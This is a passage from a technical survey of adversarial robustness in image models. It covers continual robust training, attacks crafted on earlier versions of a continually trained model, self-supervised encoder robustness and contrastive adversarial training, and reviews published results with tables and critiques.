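*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, sets out a goal for defenders who learn of new attacks over time. The model may perform less well during a short grace period after each discovery, but must then withstand every known attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a defence designed for this goal in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They kept the training images and fine-tuned a WideResNet-28-10 for ten passes after each new attack.

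Their CIFAR-10 sequence has much more variety than FGSM and PGD. It begins with perturbations of limited Euclidean length, followed by StAdv, which slightly warps the image, then the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value, and finally ReColor, which shifts colours. To limit forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits $h(x)$:

$$R(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)}\big\|h(\tilde{x})-h(x)\big\|_2.$$

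Here $C(x)$ contains the images that the attack can make from $x$, and training uses the average of $R(x)$ over the training images. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move its logits, up to a constant factor and a sampling error. If neither attack can move the logits far, robustness to one should largely carry over to the other.

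Fine-tuning only on StAdv cut accuracy under the original attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, that accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22%. The next table gives union accuracy after all four attacks, which is the share of test images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.49 | 19.20 |
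| One known attack per batch, favouring those that succeed more | 29.44 | 34.92 |
| The most damaging known attack for each image | 36.02 | – |

The penalty helped in both comparisons, but repeating old attacks helped more, so repeating them is worthwhile for a defender who can still generate them. Training from scratch on the most damaging attack for each image reached 37.44%, slightly better than any of these methods, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the sequence with the penalty and sampled attacks. Training from scratch also did better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

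Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, argue that AIR's altered images may be poor substitutes when attacks differ greatly. Their method, DDeR, adds small trainable modules to a frozen image encoder. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that selects and combines modules. The type of attack is unknown at test time, so another network chooses the router. To train that network without old images, DDeR stores the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier attack and uses these statistics to generate artificial features.

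After five attacks on ImageNet, DDeR reported 70.34% clean accuracy and 68.49% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It is hard to believe that an attacker with full knowledge of the model would lower accuracy by less than two points. Even the WideResNet-94-16 that leads on CIFAR-10 loses 20 points at that budget. The paper describes test data generated by each attack method but does not make clear whether the attacks targeted the finished model. If they did, the choice between routers could have disrupted their gradients. An attack on the complete system, including that choice, would help show whether the reported robustness is real.

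A defence might eventually be trained on enough attacks that new ones add little. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), which gives the defender limited memory and only a few examples of each attack, reports that performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew. For language models, *COPA* (2026) trains on a sequence of nine kinds of prompt injection, in which text hidden in the input is meant to redirect the model, but it relies on a replay buffer of stored examples balanced across the earlier kinds.

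## Attacks made with earlier versions of a model

Each update to a continual learner leaves an older version behind. Defences such as FLAIR use that version to preserve robustness, but an attacker who obtains a copy can use it to craft attacks on the updated model. The copy might come from a leak, or from a public release that the owner continued to train in private.

Security research usually distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the target model and can follow its gradients, from black-box attackers, who do not. A black-box attacker often trains a surrogate model on similar data in the hope that adversarial examples made on it will transfer, meaning that they will also fool the target. An attacker with an earlier version of a continual learner falls between the two. This attacker lacks the current weights but can use the earlier version as a surrogate. That version learned the same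 early tasks, and later training usually started from its weights.

Let $f_j$ be the model after stage $j$, and let $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ be an adversarial example made on the stage $i$ model from an image $x$ with label $y$. Over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of test images, the attack success rate from stage $i$ to a later stage $j$ is

$$\text{ASR}_{i\to j}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{1}\big[f_j(x_i^{\text{adv}})\neq y\big].$$

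Setting $i=j$ gives the ordinary white-box attack. A continual learner may misclassify many unaltered images from old classes. Unless $\mathcal{X}$ excludes the misclassified images, forgetting counts as a successful attack.

An attacker also has partial knowledge of a model when a company fine-tunes a public encoder and keeps the result private. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers on top of 21 public encoders. Their "backbone attack" uses only the encoder and moves an image's features away from their original direction. It was often nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the finished classifier. It also beat a black-box attack that was limited to ten queries per image, which is very few. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) similarly argues that one public encoder for brain recordings can expose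 many private models built on it.

### Nine stages later, most examples still work

In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee measured how well adversarial examples made with earlier versions of a model work against later versions. They made the examples with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and tested four continual-learning methods on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR100.

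The clearest result comes from iCaRL on Split-CIFAR100. PGD examples made on the stage 1 model, which had learned only ten of the 100 classes, still fooled the stage 10 model 70.2% of the time, after nine more rounds of training. PGD run directly on the stage 10 model succeeded 89.1% of the time, so using the earlier model reduced the attack's success by only about a fifth.

Transfer rates were much lower for three of the four methods on Split-MNIST, the sequence of handwritten digits, so the danger depends on the data and the learning method.

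AutoAttack examples also transferred less well than PGD examples, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test of a model that the attacker can access directly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a likely reason. An example that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may fall on the correct side of the target's slightly different boundary, while one that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to cross both. AutoAttack needs only to find some misclassified version of each image, and one of its components searches for the smallest change that works. A low transfer rate for AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from attacks made with its earlier versions.

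### Similar gradients and steeper slopes

Kim and Lee propose two reasons why attacks made with an earlier version of a model also fool later versions. Successive versions resemble each other, so they share weaknesses, and later versions are also easier to fool because their outputs change more steeply around the decision boundary.

Demontis and colleagues' analysis shows how the two would combine. Suppose the attacker may change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the two models' losses at that image. The best small perturbation for the surrogate points along $g_i$, and it raises the target's loss by approximately

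$$\Delta L_{i\to j}\approx\epsilon\,\frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{\|g_i\|_2}=\epsilon\,\|g_j\|_2\cos(g_i,g_j).$$

The cosine measures how well the two gradients line up, and $\|g_j\|_2$ is the steepness of the target's loss. In a white-box attack the cosine is 1.

For example, suppose the early model's gradient has length 1, the later model's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6. An attack from the early model raises the later model's loss by $1.2\epsilon$, while an attack from the later model raises the early model's loss by $0.6\epsilon$. The cosine is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the length of the target model's gradient.

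Kim and Lee found that adversarial examples transferred better from earlier versions of a model to later ones than in the other direction. Similarity between versions cannot explain this alone, since it is the same in both directions.

To measure steepness, they estimated the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change near a given input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(x)=\max_{\substack{u,v\in B(x)\\u\neq v}}\frac{|h(u)-h(v)|}{\|u-v\|}.$$

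Here $B(x)$ is a small region around the image and $h$ is the output of interest. The constant grew across stages, so the same small perturbation could move a later model's output further. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) gives some independent evidence that steepness matters. In local experiments with several architectures and nine attacks, the examples that transferred best tended to have larger loss gradients on the target model.

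However, how easily a model can be fooled depends on its Lipschitz constant relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes, not on the constant alone. Doubling all the raw class scores doubles the constant, but it also doubles that lead and leaves every decision unchanged.

The evidence that similarity explains transfer is that attacks transferred better between versions that were more alike. But a sequence of ten tasks gives only nine earlier versions to compare with the last one, and each inherits its weights from the one before, so the comparisons are not independent. Many other quantities, such as the number of classes, the amount of training and the extent of forgetting, also change steadily from stage to stage, and any two of them will correlate over so short a series.

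The number of classes could produce the asymmetry even without a change in steepness. On Split-CIFAR100, the stage 1 model chooses among ten classes and the stage 10 model among 100, so a perturbation has many more ways to cause an error in the later model. Restricting the later model to the first ten classes would test this. The current results are consistent with both proposed causes but do not show how much each contributes.

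### Defended models remain exposed

Kim and Lee also attacked models trained with the defences TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR100, and concluded that none was effective enough. Examples made at stage 9 with FGSM, a simple attack, could still fool a defended stage 10 model nearly half the time.

This is unsurprising, since even FLAIR+ had low robust accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 when Cho and colleagues attacked it directly. A white-box attacker can also try examples made with older versions, and a model that withstood every perturbation within the budget would withstand these too. Stage transfer matters most for models that depend on keeping their current weights secret.

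FLAIR's design might even help old adversarial examples keep working against new networks. It trains each new network to respond to an attack much as the previous one did. This limits growth in steepness, but it should also keep the two networks' gradients aligned, which is the other factor that helps attacks transfer. Measuring steepness and alignment with and without FLAIR's matching term would settle the question.

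### Examples built to outlast updates

A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong answer, is less likely to keep working after a model is updated than an attack that succeeds with any error. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that several existing targeted attacks lost much of their effect after an update of just 30 classes. They designed a method, SAE, to make targeted examples last longer.

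SAE assumes an attacker who has the first version of the model and knows the names of all the classes it will ever learn, but doesn't have its training data or any later version. It produces a single perturbation meant to make the model classify any image as a chosen target class. An attack fitted only to the first model tends to exploit quirks that later training removes, so SAE also uses CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, to steer the perturbation towards general features of the target class. It also discards images that already resemble the target from those used to train the perturbation, and varies the rest.

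Liu and colleagues tested ten target classes and nine learning methods, with ten tasks of ten classes each. Their main measure is the success rate averaged over all ten versions of the model. The table shows this rate in per cent for SAE and two existing attacks. MIFGSM relies only on the first model's gradients, while UnivIntruder also uses CLIP. Clean accuracy is averaged over the ten stages.

| Learning method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | MIFGSM, CIFAR-100 | UnivIntruder, CIFAR-100 | SAE, CIFAR-100 | SAE, ImageNet-100 |
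|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune, no countermeasure | 26.23 | 7.29 | 4.85 | 9.38 | 6.04 |
| Replay | 58.38 | 13.41 | 31.23 | 37.56 | 18.92 |
| MEMO, expanding network | 71.69 | 21.71 | 34.82 | 52.72 | 32.88 |
| DER, expanding network | 70.90 | 36.85 | 40.23 | 63.07 | 32.62 |
| Foster, expanding network | 64.89 | 17.93 | 31.23 | 49.47 | 22.53 |
| WA, corrects bias to new classes | 65.54 | 16.51 | 41.82 | 63.51 | 24.09 |
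| BiC, corrects bias to new classes | 60.39 | 18.95 | 33.62 | 53.14 | 24.70 |
| iCaRL, distillation | 62.85 | 17.94 | 32.43 | 36.49 | 21.74 |
| PodNet, distillation | 55.65 | 44.17 | 42.20 | 85.30 | 83.89 |
| Average | 59.61 | 21.64 | 32.49 | 50.07 | 29.71 |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 31.28 points, but this compares SAE with the mean of six other attacks, several of which scored close to zero. On CIFAR-100, SAE beat the best existing attack, UnivIntruder, by 17.6 points. On ImageNet-100, the best existing attack was MIFGSM, which averaged 20.84%, and SAE beat it by 8.9 points.

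The averages also include the first version, which the attacker already has. Leaving it out lowers SAE's average over the two datasets from 39.9% to 35.45%. Most of the gain comes from guiding the attack with both CLIP and the first model, which raised the CIFAR-100 average by 21 points over using the first model's gradients alone. Adding the image filter and augmentation raised it by another seven points.

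The differences between learning methods are relevant to Kim and Lee's similarity explanation. An attack can hardly steer a model towards a target class the model has forgotten, and SAE did worst against Finetune, which forgets the most. SAE did best against PodNet, which distils features from inside the old network as well as its final outputs. MIFGSM, whose examples depend entirely on the first model, also stayed effective longest against PodNet. Keeping a network close to its predecessor is the usual remedy for forgetting, but it seems to preserve the predecessor's weaknesses too. PodNet also raises SAE's ImageNet-100 average considerably, which would be 22.9% without it.

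These attacks had a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR images. With "skyscraper" as the target, the average success rate over five learning methods fell from 77.37% at 32/255 to 54.15% at 16/255, though skyscraper was the second-easiest of the ten targets. The paper states that average success exceeded 50% for every target, but in its table five targets are below 50%, with "cloud" lowest at 18.22%.

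Adversarial training reduced SAE's success rate against skyscraper from 70.97% to 41.26% with iCaRL and from 62.35% to 51.26% with Foster, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points in each case. If that training used the usual perturbation size of 8/255, it was unlikely to protect against perturbations four times as large.

### Updates that disrupt old attacks

Retraining can also make attacks built on an earlier version of a model ineffective. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) tested three classifiers that separate malicious network traffic from harmless traffic, retraining them daily on a mixture of old and new records. Attacks that used the current model's gradients greatly reduced the accuracy of all three. When the attacks used gradients from the day before, every classifier stayed above 90% accuracy,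 although none had trained on adversarial examples.

The experiment covered only three days of a single dataset, and its result for the linear support vector machine is puzzling. That model's gradient points along the same line for every input, so an old perturbation can lose its effect only if retraining substantially changes the weights. Such a change is unexpected when the new training data includes the old, though the traffic may have differed a great deal from one day to the next. Old perturbations would be much more likely to work against an image classifier that keeps most of its features through an update.

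*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an updated model could misclassify adversarial examples that the old version had classified correctly, even when its overall robustness had improved. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep failed examples and try them again after each update. Penalizing these new errors during training reduced their number.

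Owners could instead make successive versions different from each other. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) did this for models whose weights might leak. They trained each version from scratch on the original data plus artificial images chosen to give it different weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.4%, and adversarial examples made on one version fooled another 19% of the time on average. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data gave much less protection.

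The protection weakened as more versions leaked. When attackers combined all seven earlier versions, they fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter designed to detect examples made on leaked versions cut this to 22.5%. A continual learner could accumulate as many old versions, but the defence would be hard to reproduce because each version must be trained from scratch on the full dataset, which the learner no longer has.

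## How robust self-supervised encoders are without a defence

Many image models use a public encoder trained on unlabelled images and inherit its weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether such encoders are more fragile than supervised ones. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) found contrastive encoders more sensitive to small perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one and found most of them more robust.

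These undefended encoders differ in robustness only under weak attacks. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Gupta and colleagues' supervised and contrastive networks both had 0.0% accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. The findings conflict only at much smaller budgets.

### Even spacing puts images near class boundaries

A contrastive encoder $f$ turns each image into a point on a hypersphere, the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. For an image $x$, training uses a second view of the same image, $x^+$, and other images from the batch, $x_i^-$, called negatives. It lowers the loss

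$$-\log\frac{s(x,x^+)}{s(x,x^+)+\sum_i s(x,x_i^-)},\qquad s(x,y)=e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. This pulls the two views together and pushes $x$ away from all the negatives. Without labels, the encoder also pushes apart photographs of two different cats. Such a pair is a false negative. On CIFAR-10, about one in ten of the other images in a batch is a false negative.

When training pushes every image's features away from every other's, the features spread almost evenly over the hypersphere. Gupta and colleagues argue that this leaves more of them close to a class boundary. Suppose the features lie on a circle, with cats in the upper half and dogs in the lower half, and an attacker can rotate any feature by up to 20 degrees. If the cats fill their half evenly, 40/180 or 22% of them lie within 20 degrees of a boundary, and the attacker can push these across. If supervised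 training gathers all the cats within 10 degrees of the top, they are all at least 80 degrees from the nearest boundary and the attacker can't push any across.

The example assumes that the attacker can rotate features equally far in both encoders. An encoder with well-separated classes could still be fragile if tiny pixel changes moved its features far.

### Controlled tests on CIFAR

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 passes through the data with nearly the same augmentation to isolate the effect of labels, and averaged the results of five runs. One of their methods, supervised contrastive learning, uses labels to pull together images of the same class, so it has no false negatives. In the network trained with this method, images from different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images from the same class, compared with only 1.19 times in the self-supervised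 network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | FGSM, 8/255 (%) | FGSM, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 95.4 | 29.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 24.3 |
| Self-supervised contrastive (SimCLR) | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| SimCLR with fewer false negatives | 93.5 | 33.6 | 24.9 | 19.3 |

The last row shows their remedy, which stops treating an image as a negative if its features are too similar to those of $x$. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features become more reliable. The remedy closed up to 68% of the gap between SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning in the share of clean accuracy lost under attack. The 68% is for FGSM at 16/255, where the accuracy gap was 18.4 points and the remedy raised accuracy by 11.5.

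This is good evidence that false negatives contribute to the fragility, since the remedy changes little else. But tight class clusters do not explain all the differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack at 1/255, the ordinary supervised network (13.6%) was more robust than the supervised contrastive one (11.9%), although the self-supervised network was again the weakest (8.7%).

Contrastive video encoders were also more fragile. On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, one of them had higher clean accuracy than a supervised network (75.5% vs. 59.4%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 (4.0% vs. 12.6%).

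### Seven encoders on ImageNet

Çağatan and colleagues used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested publicly released ResNet-50 encoders with a linear classifier on top. Two of the encoders, SimCLR and MoCoV3, are contrastive. BYOL and DINO train an encoder to match a slowly changing copy of itself, without negatives. SwAV assigns images to clusters. Barlow Twins and VICReg make the components of the feature vector less correlated.

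| Encoder | Clean (%) | FGSM, 0.25/255 (%) | PGD-40, 1/255 (%) | Mean, 18 per-image attacks (%) | Mean, 16 universal attacks (%) | Mean, all attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.13 | 38.83 | 0.28 | 31.39 | 37.99 | 34.50 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57 | 42.67 | 0.82 | 34.04 | 47.82 | 40.53 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 39.41 | 0.50 | 32.86 | 45.79 | 38.94 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 42.42 | 1.20 | 33.12 | 41.30 | 36.98 |
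| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 42.41 | 1.19 | 33.14 | 40.24 | 36.48 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 24.68 | 0.14 | 27.28 | 41.88 | 34.16 |
| SwAV | 75.27 | 24.71 | 0.14 | 27.87 | 37.83 | 32.56 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 24.29 | 0.20 | 26.63 | 38.25 | 32.10 |

Four of the seven self-supervised encoders had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. SimCLR also looks slightly better than the supervised encoder when measured by the share of clean accuracy lost, but only because its clean accuracy was lower.

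The averages are a poor measure of robustness against a capable attacker. According to the paper's supplement, the FGSM attacks and most of the PGD attacks had budgets of 0.25/255 or 1/255, which are 1/32 and 1/8 of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Even so, PGD at 1/255 left every encoder with at most 1.5% accuracy. CW and EADEN, two attacks that search for a small successful perturbation, left at most 0.2%.

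Attacks that barely work raise the average accuracies. One that changes a single pixel left accuracy at 66% to 73%, and TAP, which is designed to produce examples that transfer to other models, left it at 68% to 75%. A real attacker would choose the most effective attack, so MoCoV3's average of 40.5% does not estimate its accuracy against such an attacker.

About three quarters of MoCoV3's six-point lead over the supervised encoder came from universal attacks, which apply a single perturbation to every image. Under attacks tailored to each image, it led by 2.7 points.

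Some PGD results also call for caution. At a budget of 0.25/255, SimCLR kept 26.79% accuracy under 40-step PGD, more than the 24.29% it kept under single-step FGSM. Gupta and colleagues' 40-step PGD left only 10.89% at the same budget. A step size larger than the budget could explain why the first PGD attack was weaker, because each step would overshoot the limit and the attack could not refine its perturbation.

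The scores for Barlow Twins and VICReg are suspiciously similar. They differ by no more than 0.05 points under 16 of the 18 per-image attacks. On photographs of pets, the two encoders' accuracies match exactly on clean images and under both FGSM attacks. Çağatan and colleagues may have tested the same encoder twice by mistake. If so, only three of six distinct self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one.

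### Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of encoders

The two studies got nearly identical results when they tested the same public encoders with the same attack. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, BYOL scored 39.40% in Gupta and colleagues' experiments and 39.41% in Çağatan and colleagues', while SimCLR scored 24.33% and 24.29%. The earlier study tested three self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet and found that SimCLR and SwAV were weaker than the supervised encoder and BYOL was slightly stronger. The later study added MoCoV3, Barlow Twins and VICReg, which all did well, so most of the self-supervised encoders were now stronger than the supervised one.

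Results from the added encoders also show that false negatives do not by themselves determine robustness on ImageNet. MoCoV3 was among the most robust even though it uses negatives, and DINO, which uses none, was about as weak as SimCLR under FGSM. False negatives may have a smaller effect on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes, so only about one in a thousand of the other images in a batch is a false negative, compared with one in ten on CIFAR-10.

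The choice of test data and attacks can reverse the ranking of the same encoders. When Çağatan and colleagues attached linear classifiers for CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder did best under FGSM at 0.25/255, with 42.8% accuracy compared with 19.4% to 37.9% for the others. This result agrees with Gupta and colleagues. But averaged over all 34 attacks, it ranked below every self-supervised encoder except SwAV.

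The supervised baseline matters too. Gupta and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Under PGD at 1/255, the supervised version kept 27.53% accuracy, the DINO version 14.14% and the MoCoV3 version 2.42%. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCoV3 was less robust as a transformer than as a ResNet, while DINO was more robust as a transformer, but they had no supervised transformer for comparison.

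Even two supervised transformers can differ greatly in robustness. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, tested a supervised ViT-B/16 with almost the same clean accuracy as Gupta and colleagues' model. Its accuracy under PGD at the same budget was only 8.8%, less than a third of that of Gupta and colleagues' model, even though the attack used half as many steps.

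The public encoders also differ in training time, as self-supervised models usually train for longer than supervised ones. After 100 passes through ImageNet, MoCoV3 averaged 35.70% under attack. This was only 1.2 points above the supervised encoder, and MoCoV3 did slightly worse than it on per-image attacks. After 1,000 passes, MoCoV3 averaged 40.53%.

The ImageNet encoders share an architecture and training images but differ in training time, augmentation, batch size and other details, so the CIFAR experiments are the best-controlled comparison of training with and without labels. Huang and colleagues' experiments give some independent support for MoCoV3's result, though they used fine-tuned transformers. Their MoCoV3 model kept 7.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5/255, compared with 6.1% for their supervised model.

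### Projection and prediction heads

Çağatan and colleagues compared three versions of MoCo to find out why MoCoV3 did so well. Average accuracy under attack rose from 17.44% for MoCoV1 to 32.40% for MoCoV2 and 40.53% for MoCoV3. MoCoV2 added stronger augmentation and a multi-layer projection head, a small network that transforms the features before they enter the contrastive loss. MoCoV3 used larger batches and added a prediction head, which predicts the features of one view from those of the other. Users normally discard both heads after training.

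Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to the projection head and much of the second to the prediction head. But each version changed several things at once, and clean accuracy rose from 60.64% to 67.72% and then to 74.57%.

The 100-pass MoCoV3 allows a fairer comparison with MoCoV2 because its clean accuracy, 68.91%, is similar. This comparison reduces MoCoV3's lead under attack from 8.1 points to 3.3. The two are nearly equal under universal attacks, but MoCoV3 still leads by six points under per-image attacks, so the prediction head may help there.

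They also suggest that momentum, the use of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, makes models more robust. Momentum alone cannot be enough, since all three versions of MoCo use it and MoCoV1 was very fragile.

Tests of BYOL variants separate some of these factors better. Reducing the batch size to 128 lowered average accuracy under attack from 38.94% to 35.42%. Removing colour distortion from the augmentation lowered it to 28.44%, but also lowered clean accuracy by almost 11 points. The share of clean accuracy lost to per-image attacks rose only from 56% to 60%.

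### The differences shrink after fine-tuning

When Çağatan and colleagues froze the encoders and trained linear probes on nine other datasets, the encoders' robustness on ImageNet largely carried over. MoCoV3 again had the highest average accuracy under attack, 40.3%, and the supervised encoder had the lowest, 31.2%. Across the eight encoders, the share of accuracy lost on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share lost on the other datasets.

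Fine-tuning on clean images narrowed the gap. MoCoV3 averaged 51.7% and the supervised encoder 47.6%, both ahead of SimCLR and SwAV. For per-image attacks, the rank correlation with ImageNet fell from 0.79 to 0.12, so the original ranking was a very poor guide to robustness after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM, SwAV had the lowest accuracy with a linear probe (19.4%) and the highest after fine-tuning (79.9%). Vulnerability to universal attacks was more persistent, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

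At least one fine-tuning result contains an error. For photographs of aircraft, the scores listed for individual attacks repeat those from the linear probe and do not match the reported averages.

Differences were also small in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On the Pascal VOC dataset, every model with a frozen encoder lost 73% to 78% of its score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the parts added for segmentation. Alternatively, the attacks may have been too strong or too weak to reveal differences between encoders. Two of the seven attacks reduced every score to below 0.6 out of 100, while another left scores of about 70 to 77.

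On a pedestrian detection dataset, all models lost 75% to 85% of their score. Barlow Twins kept 21.9 points out of 100 and VICReg kept 14.0. If the two really were the same encoder, the eight-point difference came from training the detectors, and most of the other differences could be noise too. On COCO, a larger detection dataset, the supervised encoder lost the most, at 67%, while the others lost 50% to 60%.

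### Predicting pixels makes fine-tuned models more fragile

Masked-image models learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels, while BEiT and PeCo predict a code that summarises each patch. Huang and colleagues compared the three methods using the same ViT-B/16 architecture. They pretrained each model for the same duration, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with labels.

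| Pretraining | Clean (%) | PGD-20, 0.5/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 (%) | PGD-20, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCoV3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MAE was clearly the least robust. Huang and colleagues argue that predicting pixels trains a model to rely on fine detail, which typical attacks also alter. When they blurred away the fine detail in clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other models. This fits their explanation, though MAE differs from the other two methods in other ways too.

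The table also shows that a stronger attack can change a ranking. At 0.5/255, PeCo beat the supervised model by five points under PGD but was two points worse under AutoAttack. At 1/255, no model scored above 0.4% under AutoAttack.

These attacks targeted only the fine-tuned models, so the results do not measure the pretrained encoders' robustness. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) tested encoders without a classifier. One of its measures, breakaway risk, is the probability that an attack moves an image's features closer to those of another random image than to its own original features. None of the encoders compared was best on every measure.

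### Large encoders also fail at standard budgets

DINOv2, a larger-scale successor to DINO, has no built-in resistance to attack either. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) attached linear layers to DINO and DINOv2 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the larger of two DINOv2 models fell from 98% to zero. Every undefended encoder also fell to zero on CIFAR-100 and STL10, another set of small photographs.

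The encoders did no better on other tasks. On Pascal VOC, DINOv2's segmentation score fell from 0.83 to 0.01 out of 1 under attack. The larger model's error in estimating the distance to objects in indoor scenes rose from 0.46 to 2.74. An attack on the features alone, which needs no knowledge of the later task, did nearly as much damage to classification and segmentation but less to distance estimation.

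*DINOv3* (2025) describes its encoder as robust because it performs well on corrupted images and unfamiliar kinds of photograph. Nobody chose those changes to fool the model, so good results on them do not imply that it resists adversarial attacks.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) still treats DINOv2 as needing protection and preprocesses the image before the encoder receives it. It also tests PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen image encoder. Adversarially training that encoder would require retraining the whole model, which few users could afford.

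## Adversarial training with a contrastive loss

Adversarial training could protect self-supervised encoders, but without labels the attack cannot use the classification loss. In 2020 several research groups instead had the attack maximise the contrastive loss that the encoder already trains on.

### What the attacker maximises

The usual contrastive loss, introduced earlier, is called InfoNCE. For two views $x$ and $x^+$ of one image and views $x_i^-$ of others, it is

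$$\ell(x,x^+,\{x_i^-\})=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of two views, which runs from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. InfoNCE is a cross-entropy loss in which every image is a class of its own, so it can take the place of the labelled loss in the min-max formula:

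$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(x+\delta,\,x^+,\{x_i^-\})\Big].$$

PGD solves the inner problem as before, by following the gradient of $\ell$. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call this an instance-wise attack because it makes the encoder mistake one image for another.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the batch contains a cat and one other image, a dog. A view of the cat has a similarity of 0.9 to the other view of the same cat and 0.1 to the dog. The loss is

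$$-\log\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}}\approx0.18.$$

An attack then changes the similarities to 0.3 and 0.6. The loss rises to

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.6}}{e^{0.6}+e^{1.2}}\approx1.04,$$

and the encoder now finds the cat more like the dog than like itself. The next weight update pushes the similarities back.

Some papers leave the matching pair out of the denominator. The same similarities would then give losses of −1.6 and 0.6, so loss values from different papers may not be comparable.

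An instance-wise attack is only a proxy for an attack on the classifier trained later. It succeeds equally well by making one cat look like another, which would not harm a classifier of animal species.

### Three tests of a pretrained encoder

Researchers attach a classifier to the finished encoder in one of three ways, and the choice strongly affects the scores:

- A standard linear probe trains on clean images.
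- An adversarial linear probe trains on attacked images.
- Adversarial full fine-tuning trains the whole network, including the encoder, on attacked images.

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) leave out fine-tuning the whole network on clean images because it would not preserve robustness.

### RoCL and ACL

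Kim and colleagues' method, RoCL (robust contrastive learning), treats the attacked view as one more view of the same image. The loss pulls it towards the two clean views and pushes all three away from other images. Each attack starts from a randomly cropped and recoloured view, so the same image produces many different adversarial examples.

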